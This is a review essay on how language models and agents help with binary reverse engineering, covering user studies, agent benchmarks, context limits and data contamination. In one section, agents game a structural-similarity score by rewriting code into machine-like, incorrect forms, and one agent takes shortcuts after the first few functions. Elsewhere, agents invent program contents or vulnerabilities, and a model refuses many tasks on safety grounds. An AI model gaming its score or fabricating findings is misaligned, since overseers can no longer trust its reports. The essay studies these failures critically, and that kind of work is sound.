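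|---|---|---|---|
| Novices' understanding rate | 0.04 | 0.07 | p = 0.03 |
| Experts' understanding rate | 0.08 | Not reported | Not significant |
| Novices' annotations per program | 41 | 67 | p = 0.01 |
| Experts' annotations per program | 54 | 84 | p = 0.01 |
| Explanations with a misunderstanding | 10 of 48 | 10 of 48 | Not reported |

Basque and colleagues report a 98.55% gain for novices. The rates in the table work out to a 75% gain, but rounding could account for the difference. At the rounded rates, a novice would score about two and a half points an hour without a model and about four with one. The reported effect size is 0.38. If this is Cliff's delta, as its label in the paper implies, a randomly chosen novice session with a model would have a higher rate than one without about 69% of the time. The average gain is large, but many novices with a model were still slow.

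One novice, N15, wrote, "I would not have understood the binary half as well without the LLM". An expert, E9, worried that novices would reverse engineer many programs "without actually understanding what's going on". The study can't settle this disagreement because the paper doesn't break the gain down by type of point, and either naming more algorithms or finding more weaknesses would raise the rate.

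It is also unclear whether novices understood more or just finished sooner. The paper gives average scores of 4.79 for experts and 3.12 for novices without a model, but these match the averages over all sessions in its summary table. Perhaps the team combined sessions with and without a model by mistake. That would also explain why the paper first gives the novices' rate without a model as 0.06, about halfway between 0.04 and 0.07, and later as 0.04. The experts' 0.08 comes from the same passage and may have the same problem. If the scores are labelled correctly, though, they were the same with a model, and the whole gain came from speed.

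A difference in difficulty between the programs is a smaller concern. Both groups scored more than a point lower on Secrets than on RPC, although the team found no significant difference in sessions without a model. If more novices had the model on RPC than on Secrets, the novices' rate with the model would look too high. But even a split of 15 to 9 would raise it by only about a tenth, far too little to explain a gain of 98%. Participants' opinions don't help much because the paper reports them inconsistently. The share who agreed that the programs were similarly difficult is 87% in the text, but 31 of 48, or 65%, in the table of answers.

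Basque and colleagues conclude that novices with a model reached expert level, because their rates no longer differed significantly from the experts'. With 24 people in each group, the test could easily miss a real gap. Doria and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, later pointed out that a test for differences can't show that two groups are the same. Basque and colleagues also don't test directly whether novices gained more than experts. They report a significant gain for novices and a small, non-significant one for experts, which is weaker evidence that expertise matters than a direct test would give.

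Still, the result for experts fits the DeGPT rating study, in which professionals rated the comments lower than less experienced participants did. Ignoring the model doesn't explain the experts' result, because they asked it almost as many questions as novices did (728 against 789). E5 called the model "hit or miss on usefulness, but low effort to read the summary".

EURECOM, the French graduate school where one of the researchers works, suggests that checking the model's answers takes up the time they save. It compares the result with a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. Checking and correcting the output accounted for much of the delay. The experts in this study may also have lost time to checking, but the study didn't measure how long anyone spent on it.

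In the survey after the experiment, 44 of the 48 participants agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster, including at least 20 of the 24 experts. Like the readers of DIRTY's labels, the participants were poor judges of what helped them.

### Known algorithms and custom code

The experts' overall rate does not show that the model had opposite effects on different functions. Experts with a model differed significantly in time spent from experts without one on six functions. They were faster on four, which implemented common algorithms (TEA, heapsort, Base64 decoding and run-length compression), and slower on two, which contained code written specially for the study. On one of the slower two, a request handler, they also returned to the code up to 14 times more often.

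The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper reports it in three ways. Basque and colleagues write in the abstract that the model made known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster to analyse, in the introduction that it cut the time by 238%, and in the results that experts were at least 248% faster. Time can't fall by more than 100%, and "up to 2.4 times" is hard to reconcile with "at least 248%". The experts probably needed 30% to 40% of the usual time. On the two custom functions, they were at least 314% slower, which could mean they took three or four times as long.

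Basque and colleagues interpret this as experts spending the time they saved on the harder code. The recorded times would also fit if vague or misleading answers about custom code forced the experts to reread it.

The results for individual functions also changed as the study grew. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status*, a progress report from late 2024, covers the first 39 participants. Those with a model saved about 60 seconds per function on average. Only 4 of 51 functions showed a significant difference, and in 3 of those the model more than doubled the time. In the final paper, most of the significant differences for experts favour the model. Without a correction for multiple tests, testing about 50 functions at a threshold of 0.05 would produce two or three significant differences by chance. The paper describes such a correction in general, but doesn't give corrected values for these functions.

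The advantage on known algorithms also appears in the function names, which the team checked by hand against the originals. It accepted any name with an equivalent meaning, such as `handle_connection` for `handle_request`:

| Functions | Correct names by the model | Correct names by people |
|---|---|---|
| 13 known algorithms | 85% | 66% |
| 37 others | 57% | 65% |

The paper calls the first difference significant but prints p = 0.4, presumably a slip for 0.04. The second difference isn't significant. If every function counts equally, the model was right about 64% of the time and people about 65%, so the model was no better at naming functions overall. It was better on code with many public examples, such as the AES code in `sub_1909`.

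### A summary that names the wrong cipher

In a talk about the study, Basque and colleagues use the decryption function `sub_2609` to show how a summary can help a novice. With clearer names and tidier arithmetic, each round of its main loop looks like this:

```
right -= scramble(left) ^ (total + key[(total >> 11) & 3]);
total -= 0x9E3779B9;
left  -= scramble(right) ^ (total + key[total & 3]);
```

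Here `left` and `right` are the two halves of the block, and `scramble` stands for a few shifts, an XOR and an addition that mix the bits of one half. The decompiler's version has only placeholder names and shows all the arithmetic.

The summary is "This function decrypts one 64-bit block using TEA (Tiny Encryption Algorithm)." A novice might study the pseudocode for a long time without working this out. The best clue is the constant that the decompiler prints as −1640531527. As an unsigned 32-bit number, it is 2,654,435,769, or `9E3779B9` in hexadecimal. TEA adds this constant to a running total in every round of encryption and subtracts it in every round of decryption. Both a model and a person who has seen TEA before will recognise it.

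But the code is XTEA, not TEA. TEA's designers published XTEA later to correct weaknesses in the original. In TEA, each line of the loop always uses the same two of the key's four words. In `sub_2609`, the running total determines which word to use, through `(total >> 11) & 3` in one line and `total & 3` in the other. XTEA selects key words the same way, and the rest of the loop also matches it.

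The summary is right about the decryption, the block size and the family of ciphers. It would also have earned the point for identifying TEA, because the researchers call the cipher TEA too. The summary would be enough for an analyst who only wanted to know that the server encrypts its messages. But an analyst who copied standard TEA code into a script to communicate with the server would get unreadable output, and might look for the mistake in the key or the message format before doubting the comment.

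### Who wrote the annotations

The model clearly led to more annotations. Based on the averages in the paper, the number rose by 56% for experts and 63% for novices, less than the "at least 66%" in its abstract. To see whether the annotations helped, the team separated those the model had inserted directly from those people had made themselves.

Participants who made more annotations by hand tended to have higher understanding scores (p = 0.01). The number of annotations the model inserted had no significant relationship with the score (p = 0.34). These are only correlations, and the understanding may have come first, since people who understand a program have more to write down. A model can also insert dozens of names with one click, so the number it inserts is little indication of a participant's effort or skill.

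In the introduction, Basque and colleagues write that the model's annotations were more often unhelpful than helpful. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim. They checked the accuracy of function names, but not of types, variable names or comments, and the lack of a correlation doesn't show that most annotations were unhelpful.

Experts typed an average of about two comments per program and novices about one, so nearly all the handmade annotations were names and types. Most of the explanatory text came from the model, which received 625 requests for a function summary, or 13 per session. The plugin could insert the model's answers into the pseudocode as comments. N12 called this "an excellent feature", but N19 complained that explanations of library functions "injected big blocks of text" and made the code hard to read.

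Participants tended to have higher understanding rates when they asked the model for a summary and then renamed the function themselves, which happened 154 times. Rates also tended to be higher with two other sequences that ended with a participant acting on the model's output: changing a function's type after a summary, and renaming a function after the model had renamed its variables.

Basque and colleagues suggest that choosing a name helps people understand the code because it forces them to commit to an idea of what the function does. If the model inserts the name, the analyst can skip that step. This is plausible, but renaming a function may also just be a sign that its summary made sense. An experiment could test this by giving everyone the same summaries and letting only half of them choose their own names.

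### When people asked, and how often

Chance decided who had a model for which program, but participants decided for themselves how to use it. Comparisons between different ways of using the model are therefore much weaker evidence than the comparison between sessions with and without one. The team looked closely at the ten people with the highest understanding rates in their session with a model and the ten with the lowest:

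| Use of the model | Result | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Asking only on the first visit to a function | Average rate of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for all users | People who understood a function straight away had no reason to ask again |
| Asking repeatedly about one function | 1.71 questions per function in the top group, 3.43 in the bottom group | People ask again when they are stuck |
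| Asking about functions longer than 31 lines | 4.73 questions in the top group, 9.69 in the bottom group | Stronger readers need less help with long functions |
| Asking for vulnerabilities | Lower understanding scores (correlation of −0.35) | People ask when they can't find the weakness themselves |

The top ten also included five experts and the bottom ten only one; the rest were novices. Any habit more common among experts would therefore look like a good way to use a model, even if it had no effect on performance.

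The total number of questions didn't differ significantly between the top group (29) and the bottom group (37). Dividing these totals by the questions per function suggests that the top group asked about roughly 17 of the 26 functions and the bottom group roughly 11. SoS-VO's *Research Team Status* for early 2025 describes the same pattern, with the top performers asking about many functions but only once about each. They may have used the model to get an overview of the program and then read the important parts themselves.

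Basque and colleagues also conclude that models do worse on functions of more than 40 lines. That may well be true, but they inferred it from how often people asked about functions longer than the median of 31 lines, without grading the model's answers by function length.

The study's best-known advice is to ask the model about a function on first seeing it. Nine of the ten top performers did so. In total, 11 participants used the model this way according to the text, or 14 according to a figure. The advice fits the idea that a summary gives an analyst a quick first hypothesis, but it conflicts with Avidan and Feitelson's small experiment, in which misleading names did less harm to developers who had already studied the code. Asking first may be faster when the summary is right but riskier when it is wrong. To measure this trade-off, researchers would have to randomly assign some participants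 to read a function before asking about it.

The paper's labels can make these patterns look stronger than they are. Basque and colleagues call any correlation between 0.2 and 0.8 large, but a more common threshold is 0.5. The correlation of −0.35 between asking for vulnerabilities and the understanding score would account for about 12% of the variation in scores.

Practice with models didn't seem to help either. Participants who often used them for reverse engineering did no better with a model than the others, although they asked fewer questions, about 20 per program instead of 35. Perhaps some had learned to be careful. Participant E8 admitted to "relying a bit too much on the LLM support" and missing important details as a result.

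### Flaws that the model invented

In 20 of the 96 explanations, participants described the program incorrectly. Ten of these mistakes came from sessions with a model and ten from sessions without one, so the model didn't make misunderstandings more common overall. EURECOM instead says that model suggestions misled participants in about 20% of sessions, but that can't be right, because half of the mistakes were made without a model.

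The model introduced a kind of mistake that people didn't make without it. Most misunderstandings were wrong descriptions of something real, but three participants reported a buffer overflow in RPC that didn't exist. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside, as `sub_1909` does when its input isn't a multiple of 16 bytes. All three had asked the model to look for vulnerabilities, each in a different function, and the overflow came from its answers.

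These participants spent at least 231% more time than average on the functions in question. In the talk, Basque and colleagues describe the same figure as a slowdown in understanding rate, and add that these participants ended their sessions early with a wrong solution. The real weakness, the guessable key, was elsewhere in the program. A false vulnerability gives analysts a reason to stop looking because it looks like the answer to the whole task, whereas a false comment about what a loop does might only delay them by a few minutes.

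According to the talk, the team detected three hallucinations in 1,517 responses, or less than 1%. The team found them by reading what participants wrote, and the paper doesn't describe a check of every response, so this figure isn't an error rate. It leaves out false statements that people noticed and ignored. E22, for example, mentioned that the model had wrongly reported a use-after-free, a flaw in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

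It is fairer to compare the three invented overflows with the number of times participants asked the model for vulnerabilities, which was only 34. If all three came from those requests, participants accepted a false report in about 9% of cases. The share of reports that were false was probably higher. Participants distrusted the vulnerability feature more than any other. N15 felt "better off searching for the vulnerability myself", and E10 found the model "really good for code understanding, not good for finding complex vulnerabilities".

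The plugin's design may have made matters worse. Copying data causes an overflow only if the data exceeds the memory set aside for it, and that amount is often set in the calling function. A model given only the function that does the copying can't determine whether the caller has already checked the length, and a request to find vulnerabilities makes it more likely to report one anyway.

The participants also could not test the model's comments. An analyst at work could run the program, send it a very long message and see whether it crashed. This might have exposed the invented overflows within minutes, so they may do less harm in practice than in the study. But real programs are much larger than 26 functions, and an analyst may need hours to find an input that reaches the suspicious code.

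Newer models still invent vulnerabilities. *Refute-or-Promote*, a 2026 paper on checking vulnerability reports, describes a case in source code rather than a binary. More than 80 AI agents, some of them told to find fault, unanimously accepted a nonexistent serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library. The paper credits a single practical test with disproving it. It also describes the burden on people who have to read such reports. The developers of curl, a widely used download tool, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed ones below 5%.

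Zion Basque, the study's first author, now does some of this checking himself. In a July 2026 Hex-Rays post, *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*, he describes a hacking contest's qualifying round in which nobody on his team had a decompiler open. Agents read the binaries, while the people suggested approaches, repaired the agents' tools and discarded attacks that didn't work.

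## Autonomous agents on the same two binaries

Doria and colleagues tested how well agents understand a binary when nobody guides them. An agent is a language model that calls tools by itself over many steps. They gave nine models the two stripped programs from the study of 48 reverse engineers, RPC and Secrets, and compared the agents' written explanations with the participants'.

Each model could use 61 functions of IDA Pro, for example to decompile a function, find its callers or rename a variable. The prompt described the challenge but suggested no strategy. Like the participants, the agents had no debugger and couldn't run the programs. Each model worked on each program five times. An explanation could earn up to seven points, apparently the same points as in the earlier study except the eighth, which was for a fully correct solution.

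### The comparison with the best participants

For each program, Doria and colleagues ranked the 48 participants by understanding rate, or points per minute, and took the top ten as the reference group. They then compared only the scores. About half of the people ranked on each program had a model's help with it, so the reference group may not be purely human.

Since a test for differences can't show that two groups are equal, the team used a non-inferiority test, which asks whether the data rule out a shortfall of a full point:

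D = agent's average score − reference group's average score

An agent passes if the lower confidence limit for D is above −1. On RPC, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 6.6 and the reference group 6.7, so D was −0.1. Scores varied by about half a point in both groups, which puts the lower limit at roughly −0.6, so Claude passed. The team also corrected for running 18 such tests.

| Who explained the program | RPC | Secrets | Passed |
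|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten participants | 6.7 | 5.5 | |
| Middle 28 participants | 4.2 | 3.3 | |
| Bottom ten participants | 1.7 | 0.7 | |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 | Both |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 | Both |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 | Both |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 2.2 | Neither |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.2 | 3.4 | Neither |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 | Neither |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.2 | 2.0 | Neither |
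| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0 | 2.0 | Neither |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.0 | 2.4 | Neither |

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, but running it requires data-centre hardware. The models that fit on a single graphics card, Gemma and Qwen, did much worse.

The three successful agents took about 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11 on Secrets, while the reference group took 75 and 47. The agents' times don't include any work a person would do to check the agent's explanation.

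Such checking matters because the score counts only correct facts, so an explanation could earn six points and still contain several false statements. Basque and colleagues counted misunderstandings separately, but Doria and colleagues don't give a similar count for the agents.

Of the 90 runs, 17 scored zero. In 12 of those, all from open-weight models, the agent made at most two useful tool calls before writing a full explanation. It had hardly looked at the program, so it invented the contents. A reader might not notice this from the explanation alone but would see it at once in the log of tool calls.

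### Giving the agents better code

The team changed the code that the agents received to find out what limited the weaker ones. In one experiment, the decompiling tool returned each function's original source code. In others, the agents had no tools and received the whole program in the prompt, either decompiled or disassembled. The table gives the change in average score, and an asterisk marks changes that the paper's text reports as significant. The frontier group is GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the open-weight group is the other six models.

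| Code the models received | Open-weight, RPC | Open-weight, Secrets | Frontier, RPC | Frontier, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, through the tool | +0.67* | +0.77 | +1.07 | +0.20 |
| Whole program, decompiled by IDA | +2.73* | +1.37* | +0.80 | −0.20 |
| Whole program, decompiled by Ghidra | +2.60* | +0.57 | +0.60 | −0.53 |
| Whole program, disassembled by IDA | +0.43 | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.87 |

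The open-weight models gained far more from being given the whole decompiled program than from seeing the original names and types one function at a time. They seem to have had more trouble finding and collecting the code than reading it. Disassembly didn't help them significantly, even though it also removed the need to search.

Gemma 4 made the most useful improvement. With all of RPC in its prompt, it rose from 3.2 points to 6.8 with IDA's pseudocode and 7.0 with Ghidra's, and passed the comparison with the top participants. An analyst who can't send code to an outside company could run a model of that size locally. On Secrets, no weaker model both improved significantly and passed the comparison.

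Doria and colleagues report no significant change for the frontier models as a group, but one of the three, Gemini, may have benefited a great deal from better code. The three models gained an average of 1.07 points on RPC, or 3.2 in total. GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 were already so close to seven that together they could gain only 0.6, so Gemini, an older model, must have gained at least 2.6.

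The results for disassembly are also unclear. The paper's table gives a corrected p-value of 0.0013 for the frontier models' gain of 0.67 on RPC, which would be significant, but the text reports no significant changes for this group.

Removing the tools sometimes lowered scores. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored significantly lower on Secrets when they received the whole program as decompiled by r2dec, another decompiler, instead of working through IDA Pro. Strong models may do better when they can choose what to look at next.

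### Reading widely and rarely going back

The successful agents moved through the programs very differently from people. The team recorded how often each moved to a function at another level of the program that neither called the current one nor was called by it. It also recorded the share of function views that were repeats. These are the medians for the three successful agents and the ten best participants who had no model:

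| | Agents, RPC | People, RPC | Agents, Secrets | People, Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to an unconnected function | 82.1% | 6.7% | 73.9% | 31.4% |
| Views that were repeats | 8.0% | 85.6% | 5.9% | 76.8% |
| Share of functions viewed | 96.3% | 92.6% | 88.2% | 94.1% |

Both groups saw nearly the whole program. But at these rates, an agent that opens 26 functions of RPC makes about 28 views, while a person who opens 25 makes more than 170. Doria and colleagues call the agents' approach greedy fetching. It suits a language model because everything the agent has read stays in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, whereas a person forgets details and has to look again.

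The same three models also viewed fewer functions when the tool returned source code, on average 65% instead of 89% in RPC and 33% instead of 73% in Secrets, but their scores barely changed.

People also wrote down what they had learned, but the best-performing agents never used IDA Pro's functions for renaming, retyping and commenting, which were among the 61 tools. An analyst who opened the program afterwards would find only names like `sub_2609` and `v3`, with the agent's conclusions in a separate document. To check a claim about the guessable password, the analyst would first have to find the code it refers to. Comments beside the relevant lines would make this much easier, and an agent could presumably write them if prompted.

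### Programs that don't fit in the context window

Greedy fetching works only if the code fits in the model's context window. On RPC and Secrets, no model filled more than 14.1% of its window on average, and the strongest agents stayed below 6%. To see whether ordinary software would fit, Doria and colleagues collected 4,000 binaries, 1,000 each from Windows system files, Windows applications, Linux system files and Linux applications. They decompiled and disassembled each one with IDA Pro and counted the tokens.

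When decompiled, 1.9% of the Linux system binaries and 39.1% of the Windows applications were too large for models with a context window of at least a million tokens. Models that run on a single graphics card have smaller windows, and 20.5% of Linux applications and 66.6% of Windows applications were too large for them. Disassembly took up about twice as much room as pseudocode.

In practice, the limit comes sooner, because an agent also needs room in the window for its instructions, notes and answer. The study counted a binary as too large only if its code alone filled the window. The team had also removed programs that hide their code in a packer, as malware often does. This part of the study didn't test whether the model understands the programs that fit.

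### The grader and the published challenges

GPT-5.1 graded the experiments' 630 explanations, deciding whether to award each of 4,410 points. Three people checked 200 of its decisions about the agents, and it agreed with their consensus on 94.5%. At that error rate, it would misjudge about 0.4 points in an average explanation. Errors in both directions would mostly cancel out. If they all favoured the agents, they would be about large enough to erase the margin by which Claude Opus 4.8 passed on RPC, but too small to explain the gap of three points or more there between the successful agents and the rest.

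A more serious doubt is whether the models were trained on the programs' source code. The code for both challenges was public before some of the models finished training, and Doria and colleagues say they can't rule out exposure. The scoring rules and solutions were never public, but a model that had memorized the source code would hardly need them, since the code contains the administrator's name, the weak key and the algorithms.

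Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) show how to test for this problem in *Reveree*. They ran nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 hacking challenges from two public collections, picoCTF and NYU-CTF, where the goal was to find the flag, as in RPC. When given only the challenge descriptions, without the binaries, the models still produced some of the picoCTF flags, which they could only have memorized, but showed very little recall of the NYU-CTF ones. Most of the successful runs still succeeded after the researchers renamed or reworded the challenge, so the models were also doing real analysis. Doria and colleagues don't report a test like this for RPC and Secrets.

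*Reveree* also divides each run into eight stages, from identifying the file to producing the flag. On hard challenges, the agents usually recovered the program's structure but got stuck working out what the code meant, such as which conditions the right input had to satisfy. Few of these runs succeeded with more time or more reasoning.

### Larger programs that the models hadn't seen

RPC and Secrets are very small programs. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) wrote 19 new programs that average 16,900 lines and kept them private. They built 262 binaries from these and set six tasks for each, such as decoding files in an unknown format. A program checked the results. The agents had debuggers and could run most of the binaries.

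One of their experiments separates the effects of size and prior exposure. Two models had to work out how a compression program stored its data, in eight versions of each of three programs:

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New and private, about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8 solved | 8 of 8 solved | 5 to 7 minutes |
| A public compressor with about 200 changed lines | 8 of 8 solved | 8 of 8 solved | 10 to 11 minutes |
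| New and private, full size | 7 of 8 solved | 3 of 8 solved | 95 to 97 minutes |

The models had no trouble with small amounts of new code. RPC and Secrets are smaller still, so an agent might well have solved them without having seen them before. The full-size program was much harder, so high scores on 400 lines are weak evidence of how an agent would perform on a commercial application. These results come from only one kind of task, with one program of each type.

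Across all the binaries, the newest models did far better than slightly older ones. GPT-6 Astra completed all six tasks for 82.3% of the binaries that produced a result, compared with 31.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. But GPT-6 Astra produced a result for only 181 of the 262 binaries, largely because it refused many tasks on safety grounds. Removing the symbols lowered the four weakest models' scores by 50% to 71% but did not change GPT-6 Astra's.

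In a separate test without safeguards or spending limits, GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of the binaries at least once in four attempts, but 126 of its 1,048 attempts (12%) were incomplete or wrong. Spence and colleagues identified these with an automatic grader. An analyst with four conflicting reports on an unknown program has no grader and would have to test the claims or go back to the code.

### Agents that rewrite code to raise a score

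Some developers let an agent rewrite the decompiled code and give it an automatic score that measures whether the result is better. *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (Archibald and Thijssen, 2026) describes three attempts at this. In the first, the agent controlled Ghidra without a score. It worked carefully on the first few functions and then took shortcuts, so in programs with hundreds of functions, it properly analyzed only 10% to 15% of them.

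In the second attempt, they recompiled the agent's code after each round and compared its structure with that of the original binary. The similarity score rose from 0.5–0.7 to 0.85–0.95 in a few rounds, but the code became harder to read. In the printed example, a function that sums an array, the agent renamed the variable `result` to `rax`, after a processor register, and replaced `arr[i]` with `*(arr + rax * 8)`. These changes made the code look more like machine code, which is what the score rewarded.

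The new expression also appears to be wrong. In C, adding 8 to the address of an array moves forward eight elements, so the expression skips most of the numbers. The score mainly compared the pattern of loops and branches, which this mistake leaves unchanged.

For the third attempt, Archibald and Thijssen designed a score that includes readability:

score = gate × (0.34 × familiarity + 0.33 × simplicity + 0.33 × style)

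The gate is 1 if the recompiled program is at least 85% similar in structure to the original and 0.1 if it isn't. Familiarity measures how well a small language model predicts the code. Simplicity falls with the number of branches, the depth of nesting and the length of the function. Style falls with each fault, such as a placeholder name or an unexplained number. On 210 simple binaries, agents raised this score by an average of 0.42, and by 0.51 when they could also run a compiler.

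The gain doesn't show that the code became more useful to an analyst, because the same score was used to guide the agents and to evaluate their work. Archibald and Thijssen acknowledge this circularity and call for tests with people. The score also can't detect false annotations. Its familiarity measure excludes comments, and its style check covers only the form of a name, so a descriptive name on the wrong variable passes.

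Asjad's experiment gives a reason to worry about this, because scrambled code still came out looking readable. Scrambling also made no measurable difference to the names chosen by a model from another company, so the problem isn't limited to Claude Sonnet 5.

### Analysts who receive an agent's findings

There is much less evidence on how analysts work with an agent's findings. One of the most ambitious agents is BINREX, which writes its own analysis scripts for IDA Pro and combines their output into a report. The abstract of the BINREX paper appears in Fudan University's *USENIX Security 2026 我实验室将有 8 篇论文在会上进行分享!* (2026), a conference announcement from one of the labs behind it. BINREX completed 83.3% of 72 analysis tasks, compared with 43.1% for OpenAI's Codex agent with access to IDA. It also identified 395 previously unknown malware samples, with an average "96× efficiency gain" over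 experts.

The abstract cites a human study as further confirmation of BINREX's practical value but gives no results from it. The efficiency figure is impressive but concerns finding malware. It doesn't measure whether analysts who read BINREX's reports understood the samples, or how long they spent checking the reports.

The ratings that Liu and colleagues collected for their whole-program summaries come closer. The 27 raters were 15 professionals with at least seven years of experience and 12 doctoral researchers with at least three. They didn't know which method had produced each summary, and they had analysed each program first, so they could compare the summaries with their own findings. But because they had already done the analysis, their ratings can't measure how much time a summary saves. The raters complained most about irrelevant details, such as memory management and error handling,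 which in a whole-program summary are much like trivial comments on a line of code.

*Malaika* (2026) examines false statements directly, though in only one case study. Two agents analysed the malware Golf-Spy and listed the techniques it used from ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, listed nine techniques that the malware didn't use. Malaika, which has a second agent review the evidence before the report is final, listed three such techniques. This may be partly because Malaika generally reports fewer techniques, which gives it fewer chances to be wrong. An analyst would also want to know how many real techniques it left out.

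Hu and colleagues surveyed 48 studies and found that researchers often say too little about the people who write the prompts, check the output and decide whether to believe it. This makes it hard to tell how much of a good result is due to the model and how much to the analyst. Giving an agent's report to one group of analysts and only the binary to another would help separate the two. A few of the reports could also contain known errors, to test how many the analysts catch.
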